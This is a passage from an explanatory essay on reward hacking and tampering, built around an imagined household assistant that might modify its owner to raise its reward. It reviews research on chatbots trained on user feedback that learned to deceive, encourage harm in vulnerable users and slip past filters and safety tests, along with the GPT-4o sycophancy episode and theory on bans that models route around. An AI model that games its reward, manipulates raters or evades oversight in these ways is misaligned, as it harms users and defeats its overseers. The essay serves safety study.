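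Some arrows also give the system a reason to leave the signal alone. If the assistant relies on the owner's expression to tell when she is hungry or ill, forcing a smile removes that information, and its later actions may bring less reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that this reason disappears when the system and the reward function use different observations. For example, an assistant that tracks the owner's health through a wristband still has that information when her expression is no longer informative.

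### How a system might find the shortcut

A system may not yet have found a way to increase its reward by modifying the person, even if one exists. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced system would probably find one by experimenting. Cohen and Hutter explain the idea using the example of a magic box in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation).

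Suppose a box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the display, and an AI system receives the number in the camera's image as its reward. The display and the image have always matched, so the system can't yet tell which one determines its reward. It can find out by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the idea that reward follows the display. No test can refute the idea that reward follows the image, because every reward arrives through the camera.

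In terms of Cohen and colleagues' argument, the owner's contentment corresponds to the number on the box, and her smile in the video corresponds to the camera's image of that number. Contentment and smiling usually occur together. But if the assistant makes her smile on a miserable evening and its reward still rises, it has learned that her contentment isn't necessary for reward. If a photograph of her smiling, placed in front of the camera, also raised the reward, the assistant would learn that she isn't necessary either. An assistant that could write the final number directly wouldn't even need the image of a smile. The argument therefore covers any means of controlling the reward signal, and modifying people is only one of them.

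The argument has six assumptions, which Cohen restates in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

- An advanced system forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person does.
- It probably understands what it could gain and lose by learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
- It probably has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical signal.
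- It can test that hypothesis against the one its designers had in mind at little cost.
- If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, a system with a wide enough range of actions can probably manage it.
- An advanced system can probably beat a weaker opponent in a game, if winning is possible.

The Conversation article traces the problem of weighing the value of learning to 1933, when a pathologist asked how to divide patients between two untested treatments to cure as many as possible. If everyone gets the treatment that looks better at first, doctors may never discover that the other one works. An assistant faces the same choice between the cooking it knows and a trick it hasn't tried.

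Cohen and Hutter argue that a system that controls its camera can always use more energy to protect it from asteroids, cosmic rays or people, so they expect the system to compete with humanity for all available energy. Such a system would have to be able to defeat human opposition, whereas a household assistant that modifies its owner would need only enough skill to influence that one person.

Cohen accepts that the assumptions can fail. A program that has only ever played chess would probably be strongly biased towards the hypothesis that reward comes from winning, because any other hypothesis would have to include a whole planet, a computer and a memory cell. He doesn't expect this bias to prevent reward hacking in more useful systems, because they will need a model of the real world to do their work, and the machinery that delivers reward is part of that world.

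The downsides of an experiment can also outweigh its benefits. An assistant that ran a current through its owner's cheek as a test might not get another chance to experiment. Cohen grants that the downsides matter more for a system with a short planning horizon, and that a system that has stopped learning can't experiment at all. But asking the owner misleading questions about last night's dinner would be a test with little downside, and the owner might not notice it. Cohen gave a 30 percent chance that tests with little downside would be unavailable to at least 30 percent of the very advanced systems built by incautious developers. The figure is a personal judgement with no measurement behind it, and he deliberately skewed it towards optimism.

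Cohen also thinks Everitt and colleagues worry unnecessarily about one kind of tampering. If designers give a planning system a known reward function, the system does not need to learn a model of that function. It would then never predict that its actions could change the function, so it would never plan to change it. This may be true when the reward function is a short program that counts diamonds. But nobody can write down how a particular owner will judge an evening, so an assistant that depends on her judgement has to learn how her reactions arise. What it learns could include how its own actions affect them.

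### Whether training on reward produces a system that seeks it

The argument so far assumes that the system chooses by expected reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". During training, an algorithm adjusts the system so that whatever led to a high reward becomes more likely in future, but this does not guarantee that the finished system will have reward as its goal.

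Suppose the assistant has earned thousands of rewards by cooking well. Training may have given it a strong tendency to cook well and no tendency to raise the smile count by other means. It has never stimulated the owner's face, so no reward has strengthened that behaviour. It might correctly predict that applying an electric current to the owner's face would maximise the smile count and still make dinner, because it chooses plans that lead to good dinners.

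Byrnes, the critic of Silver and Sutton's plan, gives the example of people who avoid addictive drugs. They may expect a drug to feel extremely rewarding but refuse it because they don't want to end up caring mainly about the drug. A system with settled goals could refuse to tamper with its reward for a similar reason.

Cohen replies with a thought experiment about video games. A system is given one unfamiliar game after another and plays each 50 times. On its first attempt it can't know what counts as success, so it has to try things and do more of whatever brings reward. Cohen argues that any system that does well across many new tasks must have learned this strategy, and would find that it also works outside games. He thinks evolution built many human desires directly into the brain. If so, our lack of interest in maximising dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, would be weak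 evidence about a machine whose goals all came from reward.

The video game reply is strongest for systems that keep learning from reward while they work, as Silver and Sutton propose. Such a system must treat reward as evidence about what to do. But a player who works out how a game awards points can still refuse to use a cheat code, and a system can likewise pay attention to reward without pursuing every way of getting it. The drug example requires only a person who can foresee the drug's effect and already wants something else more, even if not all human desires come from reward.

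Even if Turner's objection is right, the owner could still be at risk, because a system that doesn't seek reward could have learned some other goal that modifying the person serves. An assistant trained on smile counts might come to aim at smiles, which it could get by forcing the owner to smile. Turner's essay also quotes Quintin Pope, another critic of the idea that trained systems seek reward, as saying that an AI would probably want control of the button that delivers its reward, if only to prevent unwanted changes to its values. An assistant could influence the owner's ratings to protect its values in this way, without caring about the reward itself.

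Training can also reinforce modification that the system never planned. If the assistant happens to say something that distorts the owner's memory of the evening, and her rating goes up, training will make such remarks more likely. A method with several unrewarding preparatory steps is much harder to find by accident. In the ten-step example, a learner that judged its first two steps by their immediate results would go back to cooking. Turner's objection is therefore much stronger against elaborate schemes than against small, easy influences that the system finds by chance during training.

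Africa and Ting note that the most advanced language models are increasingly able to tell when someone is evaluating them. That ability could help a system that seeks reward, but a system can also recognise a test without seeking a high score.

### Learners that control their own signal

Two recent experiments gave learning systems an easy way to control their own reward. They are relevant to whether ordinary training leads a system to use such a shortcut, although neither involved modifying a person.

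Africa and Ting trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three arrangements. In the control, the model's reward came from an external measure of its answer. In "honest", the model also graded itself, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In "selfgrade", the model's own grade was the reward.

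When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, while the external score stayed at about 0.05. In the control, the external score reached about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average external score. For summaries, inflation was 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it didn't, so much of it was ordinary overconfidence, and the link to reward accounts for the remaining 0.37. On film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer, inflation was only about 0.20 under self-grading.

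Under self-grading, a good summary earned no extra reward, so training gave the model no reason to write one. The fall in summary quality therefore doesn't show that a model would give up a task that still increased its reward. Mistral kept an arithmetic accuracy of 0.75 while inflating its grades. The experiment does show that training readily reinforces control of a signal when the model can control it with one short output.

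Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, kept a reward for the real task alongside the signal the system could control. In a small grid world, a program had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also had three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Reducing a need, somewhat as eating relieves hunger, earned extra reward. Metoyer measured total need by adding the squares of the three levels. Each level started at 0.5, so total need started at 0.75, and no program could earn more than 0.75 from relief in an episode.

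Some programs also had an action that instantly reset all three needs to zero. Only 2 of 80 training runs with this action learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second grid world, none of 20 runs learned the task with the action, and all 20 did without it. The needs signal helped when there was no reset action. In one setting, 11 of 20 runs solved the task with the task reward alone, and all 20 did with the needs added. When Metoyer added the reset action as well, only 1 of 20 did.

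The programs failed at the task even though succeeding would have earned them more reward. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the key-and-door world and found that a program could earn a total of at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and reaching the goal. The trained programs averaged about 0.7, nearly all of it from relief. A perfect maximiser would have tampered a little and still reached the goal, so arguments about what maximises reward don't always predict what a learner will do.

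These programs chose almost at random rather than consistently seeking relief. They used the reset on between 6 and 27 percent of steps, compared with about 14 percent for random choice among seven actions. Metoyer suggests that frequent relief drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal, but he did not test this explanation.

Metoyer fixed the problem by adding a small penalty for each reset. In the setting where only 1 of 20 runs had succeeded, 3 of 20 learned the task with a penalty of 0.01 per reset, and all 20 did with a penalty of 0.1. Such a small penalty could work partly because the cap on relief limits the total gain from tampering, however long the episode lasts. The household assistant's total gain has no such cap, so each extra step of smiling increases the penalty needed to outweigh it. Metoyer's program also penalised every reset automatically, whereas the assistant's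 designers would first have to notice that it had changed the owner.

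## What trained systems have done to the people who rate them

In the experiments by Africa and Ting and by Metoyer, the learning system controlled its own signal directly. A system that people rate has to affect those people to get a better score. Language models have learned to influence their raters in training, although only through words and mostly with simulated people.

### Training a chatbot on its users' ratings

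Companies that run chatbots can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users at no cost, which makes the clicks a tempting source of reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a language model learns from such feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developer had already trained it to avoid harmful replies, and repeated this cycle:

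1. The model answers a batch of simulated users.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely.

In most settings, another copy of Llama played the user. It gave each possible rating a probability, and the reward was the average rating weighted by those probabilities. If it gave 6 and 8 a probability of one half each, the reward was 7. The training step used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a good or bad label for each reply, so it suits thumbs-up data better than methods that require people to compare two answers.

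The researchers wrote four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings.

| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A strong urge towards something harmful, such as gambling, theft or violence | To encourage it |
| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, which fails because of an error | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
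| Advice | Doubts about whether to try something risky, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well in most of these conversations, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. It learned harmful behaviour within a few cycles and became more extreme with more training. This surprised the researchers, because with their method new behaviour arises only through random variation in the model's replies. A slightly more encouraging reply probably earned a slightly better rating, so training could lead the model to open encouragement in small steps.

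The advice setting also rewarded the model for changing what users did. A simulated user who took the risk had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to influence the user's decision first and get the higher rating afterwards, over two exchanges.

### Finding the users who can be swayed

A real client might well prefer a therapist who tells hard truths to one who praises an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which only some users, called "gameable," rewarded harmful encouragement. The model received notes about each user, similar to the memory feature of a commercial chatbot. The notes on gameable users included a trait that suggested gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, while the notes on other users suggested independence.

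Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This earned more reward than treating everyone alike, because most users would not have approved of the encouragement and gameable users would not have approved of good advice.

One test case was a restaurant owner addicted to methamphetamine who had been clean for three days. He was exhausted at work and asked whether a small dose might get him through the week. A model trained with a user population that was 10 percent gameable was given two versions of the notes about him. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model told him to take the drug and not to feel guilty. When they described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, it praised him for staying clean for three days and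 challenged his belief that he needed the drug for his job.

In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the notes didn't mention gullibility. They differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, yet the model learned to target the gameable users even faster than before. In another version, the opening messages were identical, and the model had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with the others.

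When the researchers asked the trained model to write down its reasoning before it replied, it nearly always justified the encouragement as good for the user. With the restaurant owner, it also wrote about validating his beliefs so that he would keep coming back. Williams and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply. The restaurant owner would get the same advice whether the model sought approval or had only acquired habits that training rewarded.

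### Safeguards that missed the behaviour

Developers normally test a model before release, but these tests can miss harmful behaviour such as encouraging drug use. Williams and colleagues ran two standard tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users even when it is unwarranted, and one test of toxic language. The trained models often scored no worse than the original, and the scores did not differ at all when only 2 percent of users in training had been gameable. The tests consisted of general questions, which are unlikely to contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

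The researchers also tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing conventional safety examples into the training data. Even at 75 percent of the data, these examples did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting. They did improve the test scores, so a developer relying on the tests would have thought the model safer than it was.

Filtering worked better, but only in some settings. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed harmful conversations before they could serve as good examples. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to put users off their trips instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The filter let many of these conversations through, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deceptive.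 This behaviour is harder for users to discover than a false booking, which will come to light at the airport, because someone who has been talked out of a trip may never learn that the booking failed.

In therapy conversations, the filter removed open encouragement of harmful behaviour, but the model still learned this encouragement from the borderline conversations that remained. Williams and colleagues tried several versions of the filter, including one with written principles and one that graded harm on a five-point scale, but none was clearly the best.

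### What simulated users can show

These experiments show that if some raters reward harmful replies, a simple training method can find those replies and the raters who like them, even when it starts from a model with safety training. Harmful behaviour increased in three sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model as well as in Llama. But the experiments can't show how many real people would reward such replies. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail or for risky choices to reliably turn out well. They argue that the problem would arise even if only a small minority of users were gameable.

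The simulated users also existed for only one or two exchanges. The experiment therefore could not detect whether the trained model's replies would make a person dependent on the chatbot over months or change how they remembered the previous week.

Older research suggests that what a system learns from simulated people can work on real ones. In 2020, Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan recorded people's choices in laboratory games and trained a neural network to imitate them. They used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against that network, then tested the adversary on real participants. In one game, people repeatedly chose between two options while the adversary decided which choices earned a reward. It had to assign the same number of rewards to both options, yet people picked the option it was steering them towards about 70 percent of the time. Other adversaries led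 people to make more mistakes in a task that required holding back a response, and influenced how they shared money with a partner.

Dezfouli and his co-authors fitted their simulated players to choices that people made in the same games. Llama was only told to act like a therapy client, so its ratings are weaker evidence about what real clients would reward. Dezfouli's adversaries were trained to steer players toward particular choices, whereas nobody asked the chatbot to influence anyone.

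Some evidence also comes from human raters. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Jiaxin Wen and others in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead people into approving wrong answers to factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with users than with paid raters, because a model usually knows nothing about a paid rater and so can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

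They also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that the training caused the replies. Chatbots can be agreeable for other reasons, including the text they first learned from.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which user ratings probably helped to make a widely used chatbot worse. The company released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday,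 which took about 24 hours.

The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but says it can favour agreeable replies. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the click data probably amplified the shift. The company did not report what would have happened without the clicks, so how much they contributed is unknown.

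Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the model and compared measures such as their ratings and how much they used it. The users seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and decided to go ahead because of the users' response. The trial relied partly on the same kind of signal as the training, so a model that had learned to please users at their expense could be expected to do well in both.

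In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should discourage replies that people regret a week later. It could also reward the model for changing users in lasting ways, because someone who has come to depend on the chatbot may still be satisfied after six months.

### Whether agreement earns better ratings

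OpenAI's account describes the model's replies but does not measure their effects on users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured such effects in three experiments with 2,405 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often. When users of an online forum had agreed that someone was in the wrong, the models sided with that person in 51 percent of cases.

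In one of the experiments, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set the chatbot either to endorse the participant's actions or to disapprove of them. People who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right than people who talked to the disapproving one, and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

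The effects were larger in the two experiments where people imagined a conflict and read a single reply. Their belief that they were in the right was 62 percent higher with agreeing replies than with disapproving ones in one experiment, and 43 percent higher in the other. Participants also apologised or admitted fault in 75 percent of their letters to the other person with the disapproving replies, compared with 50 percent with the agreeing replies.

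People nevertheless preferred the version that distorted their judgement. Across the three experiments, they rated the quality of agreeing replies 9 to 15 percent higher, trusted the model more and were about 13 percent more inclined to return to it. Some described it as "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from an AI did not weaken its effect, nor did giving it a more machine-like tone. A company that trained a model on these ratings would push it towards agreeing with users, and the ratings would not show the harm to the other person in the conflict.

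Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference could therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an agreeing AI with one that offered several perspectives without taking a side. Its main finding, given in the title, is about how interactions with other people feel after using the AI.

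In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and with no such instructions. A simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer. The model ended with the right answer 81.9 percent of the time when told to be objective, 59.6 percent with no such instructions, 44.7 percent when told to be mildly sycophantic and 8.7 percent when told to be strongly sycophantic.

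Then 200 people each discussed policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, the objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. For satisfaction, the objective version averaged 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary chatbot. But the two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary chatbot on respect, satisfaction or trust. The ordinary chatbot already agreed with users 72 to 80 percent of the time in tests of opinion, so extra flattery may have had little room to raise its ratings.

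This limits how far ratings alone would push a model. Training could reward it for moving from blunt accuracy to the agreeableness of an ordinary chatbot, but might not reward it for going further with most users. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model went further because its gameable users kept rewarding more encouragement.

Naveed and Fain also found less influence on people's views. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37 percent of discussions, with no significant difference between the versions. They lost confidence after 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective chatbot and 3.6 percent with the ordinary one, though the overall difference between versions was of borderline significance after statistical correction. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails with the chatbot's help, and the finished emails were of similar quality whichever version they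 used.

The two sets of results are consistent if a chatbot's influence depends on the subject. Someone describing a quarrel has more of a stake in being right than someone discussing plastic bags, and is the chatbot's only source of information about the quarrel. Strong political views may be more like quarrels. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes an experiment by Steve Rathje and others in which people stated their views on gun control and then talked to an ordinary, a validating or a disagreeable chatbot. According to Naveed and Fain's summary, sycophantic conversations made attitudes more extreme and more certain.

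In all these studies, researchers decided how the chatbot would behave, and participants' ratings did not train it. The studies therefore support two separate claims, that agreement can earn better ratings and that it can change what people think of themselves. Williams and colleagues did train a system on ratings, and it learned what earned them, but their raters were simulated. The GPT-4o update involved real training and real users, but there was no controlled comparison or measurement of how the users changed.

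### From words to physical means

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), notes that AI-generated content can be as influential as human-written content in experiments. It treats manipulation mainly as malicious use, in which a person deliberately uses AI to influence someone. Feedback training can also produce manipulation that nobody intended, because the company wants satisfied users and training reinforces whatever satisfies them.

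Bengio and colleagues also warn that evidence about AI risks emerges slowly while capabilities improve quickly. Evidence for direct modification is especially scarce. Researchers have observed flattery in a released product, and deception and targeting in models trained on simulated users. The claim that a more capable system would force people to smile or stimulate their brains to increase its reward is an inference, because no experiment described here gave a system the means to do either.

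Williams and colleagues call what they found "feedback gaming" rather than "feedback tampering", a term they think better suits deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in what a person values. Their chatbot mostly won approval from users who were already disposed to give it, whereas an electrode could produce approval in someone with no such disposition.

Training could reinforce passing an electric current through a rater's cheek just as it reinforces praise, but physical methods are harder to discover through training because they usually take preparation. When Williams and colleagues tried to train their models to plan up to ten steps ahead, training became unstable and produced no more harm than planning one or two steps ahead. They attributed this to the weakness of their method, so until a better one exists, we can infer little from their results about schemes that need many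 steps to succeed.

A brain implant that learned its settings from the patient's reported mood wouldn't need such a scheme, because it could find effective settings gradually, much as the therapy chatbot moved towards encouragement. A researcher could test this safely in a simulation where the system can do something useful, such as housework, or stimulate a simulated person whose responses are fitted to data from real patients. If the system used the stimulator more when its reward depended on reported mood than when it depended on an independent measure of the home, the reward would be the likely cause. If it kept doing the housework after long training in which it had often tried the stimulator and found that it earned more reward, this would count against the inference.

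Researchers could use false memories to test, without electrodes, whether a chatbot learns to change the people who rate it. In the experiments with misleading chatbots, the experimenters chose the falsehoods. A new experiment could instead reward a chatbot for the rating a volunteer gives to a harmless past event, and check whether it learns without instruction to distort the volunteer's memory before asking for the rating. A positive result would show that a system can learn through training to change a person, with effects that outlast the conversation. Showing the same for the body or brain would still require a physical device and an independent check on whether the person had benefited.

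## Why prohibitions and better definitions leave gaps

An engineer who learns that the household assistant might force its owner to smile has two obvious repairs: forbid the trick, or reward something better than smiles. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, tried both on an imaginary machine far more capable than any person. The philosopher John Danaher retold the sequence for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies:

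1. The programmers tell the machine to make people smile. It paralyses their facial muscles in a permanent grin.
2. They tell it to make people smile without directly interfering with their facial muscles. It stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles.
3. They tell it to make people happy. It implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains and leaves the current on.

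The ban in the second step rules out the easiest method, but the goal is still a facial expression. The motor cortex normally controls the facial muscles, so applying a current there produces the same smile without touching the face.

The third step changes the goal from the expression to the experience that normally causes it, so a miserable person's grin no longer counts. This is an improvement, but an electric current can produce the experience too. Fried's teenage patient felt amused whenever her doctors stimulated the right spot in her brain, whatever was happening in the room.

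Danaher explains that programmers would miss such methods because habit filters them out. When people hear "make us smile", they think of jokes and don't consider paralysis. A machine may have no such filter. Bostrom adds that his examples are only a few of many, and that people may be unable to think of some others.

Defining the goal more carefully is hard. "Computer languages do not contain terms such as 'happiness' as primitives," Bostrom writes, so a programmer has to build the definition out of mathematical operations and memory addresses. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, finds the same difficulty in a goal as mundane as making paperclips. Programmers would have to decide whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that snap when used. They could settle some of these questions in advance, but many would remain. Showing the machine a sample clip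 wouldn't settle them either, because the sample doesn't specify in which respects other clips should resemble it.

A reward model learns from examples instead of a written definition. But if the examples come from ordinary homes, where nobody has electrodes, they fit "the owner is content" and "the corners of her mouth are up" almost equally well.

Several measures together are harder to cheat than one. Petersen suggests that rewards from several kinds of perception might stop a machine from earning its reward with photographs of paperclips. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system against a set of plausible reward functions, all sufficiently correlated with the true one, so that it can't rely on the quirks of any single function. Using several measures helps when they fail in different ways. But the owner's smile, tone of voice and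 satisfaction report all come from the same person, and an electric current that made her merry could raise all three.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes what happens when programmers keep adding bans. In its example, an AI has the goal of human happiness, defined in terms of brain states. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Encouraged, the programmers give it more computing power, which expands its options to include giving people heroin. They notice the plan in time and subtract 100 points from the value of any outcome in which the AI administers heroin. Then the AI becomes a little more capable, and the cycle repeats.

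| What the programmers penalise | What the AI plans next |
|---|---|
| Giving people heroin | Giving them cocaine |
| Giving them any drug on the list of prohibited drugs | Inventing a happiness drug that isn't on the list |
| Forcibly giving them any psychoactive drug | Building a separate machine to administer heroin |
| Machines forcibly administering heroin | Paying people to administer it |
| Anyone giving happiness drugs to unwilling people | Advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily |
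| AIs persuading people to use drugs | Taking out the garbage again |

The programmers have to word the fifth penalty carefully so that the AI doesn't try to close the better parts of psychiatric hospitals. After they add the sixth, everything seems fine. The AI keeps improving until nobody can edit it against its will, and then it notices that it could alter human brains so that they produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

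In round i the AI has preferences Uᵢ, and its best attainable plan is Xᵢ. The programmers dislike Xᵢ, so they add a penalty Pᵢ, which gives the new preferences Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ. When the AI next gains new options, its new best plan is often very similar to Xᵢ but just outside what Pᵢ covers. Heroin ranked first because it easily produces intense happiness, and penalizing heroin doesn't lower the value of other plans that do the same.

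The story is invented, but trained systems have done similar things. When Williams and colleagues filtered out false claims of successful bookings, their chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling. In a comment on Stuart Armstrong's essay *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a reader mentions an older case, Lenat's program Eurisko, which generated strategies for a naval wargame. After changes to the rules, Eurisko repeatedly found a nearby strategy that was still legal.

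Arbital gives three preconditions for the problem. The system must search for options that meet a criterion, there must be too many options for anyone to check, and the criterion must not fully capture what people value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because a programmer who bans the central square can inspect the other eight and confirm that none is equivalent to it. Chess has too many positions to inspect, but it fails the third condition because the program's definition of winning is exact, so nobody needs to keep patching it. An assistant that works in a real home and is rewarded for smiles meets all three.

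### What a list of bans has to cover

A list of bans works only if it covers every available action that scores above the best intended one. Let A be the set of plans that the system can find and carry out, R(a) the total reward it expects from plan a, and a* the highest-scoring plan in A that does the intended task. If B is the set of banned plans, then a system that maximises reward will choose a* only if a* is not in B and

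every plan a in A with R(a) > R(a*) is also in B.

Plans that tie with a* need a ban too, since the system has no reason to prefer a* to them.

Suppose honest housework earns the assistant a reward of 3.5 over ten days (all figures here are invented). Passing a current through the owner's cheek would earn 8.4, slipping a drug into her tea would earn 7, and showing her slapstick clips all day would earn 5. If the engineer bans the current, the assistant uses the drug. If he bans both, it plays the clips. Each ban lowers the assistant's reward and spares the owner an injury, but the assistant doesn't clean the house until he bans the clips too.

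A ban can also be too broad. If part of the assistant's job is to help the owner out of bed, a ban on touching her may exclude a* itself. The best remaining honest plan then scores lower, so more ways of cheating score above it.

Greater capability adds plans to A. Some of them will be better ways to do housework, which raises R(a*) and leaves fewer cheats above it. But honest work is unlikely to earn as much reward as a smile forced by electric current, which can last as long as the current does. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) predicted that reward hacking would become more common as systems and their environments became more complex. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar prediction and advises designers who give a system new tools to widen their evaluation to cover what the tools can affect, or accept more reward hacking. It also conjectures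 that beyond some level of capability, a system might actively undermine improvements to its evaluation.

### When raising one reward can never lower another

Some imperfect rewards are harmless, and it would be useful to know which. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when a system can raise one reward without any risk of lowering another. Their result concerns policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and J(π) stands for the total reward that policy π can expect, with later rewards counting for less. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

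J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then looks like an improvement by the first measure but is a loss by the second. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the reward functions are unhackable.

In one example, a robot chooses which rooms to clean from an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because a choice that scores higher than another is never worth less to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth more to the owner.

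The first reward is safe only while the robot makes definite choices. If the robot can choose at random, the reward can give a higher score to a policy that is worse for the owner. For example, a policy of cleaning only the attic earns 1 point and is worth 1 to the owner. A policy of always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic nine times out of ten, earns only 0.9 points but is worth 1.9 to the owner.

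Theorem 1 generalises this to any environment with finitely many states and actions, and to any set of policies that contains an open set. Containing an open set means roughly that the action probabilities of some policy can vary a little in every direction without the policy leaving the set. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The abstract mentions only the second case.

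The proof relies on expected reward being a weighted sum of the rewards for each state and action, where each weight is how often the policy visits that combination. Expected reward under each function therefore rises at a constant rate in one direction across the space of possible visit frequencies. If two functions rise in different directions, some change in the frequencies increases expected reward under one and decreases it under the other. From any point in an open set, that change can be made small enough to stay inside the set.

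Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies when the system is restricted to good policies, meaning all those within any fixed distance of the best achievable reward, or to policies that are nearly free of randomness. As long as the system still has some choice, the theorem also applies after forbidden actions are deleted, because the result is a smaller environment. So after any list of bans, the smile count and the owner's real interests will rank some pair of policies in opposite order, unless the bans happen to make the two rankings match or make all the remaining policies tie in one of them.

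But a conflict somewhere may be harmless. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to find the conflicting policies or how much harm they would do, and a loss of a thousandth of a point counts as much as a catastrophe. The definition is also symmetrical, so it includes cases that nobody worries about. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable partly because the robot could in theory neglect the dishes and solve climate change instead. The theorem also doesn't show that the highest-scoring policy is bad, and Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier proof that any desired behaviour is optimal under some reward function. They stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

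The result is more hopeful for finite sets of policies. Theorem 2 states that, on such a set, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some other reward function that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a small gap in the original statement, which must also exclude sets of policies whose visit frequencies all lie on a single line. The theorem guarantees only that a safe imperfect reward exists, so it gives an engineer no reason to think that the smile count is such a reward.

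The assistant may have to predict a plan's effects on the owner to know whether a ban applies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that when the set of policies is large, a system that plans with an imperfect model of the world will almost unavoidably rank some pair of policies in the wrong order.

### Banning modification in general

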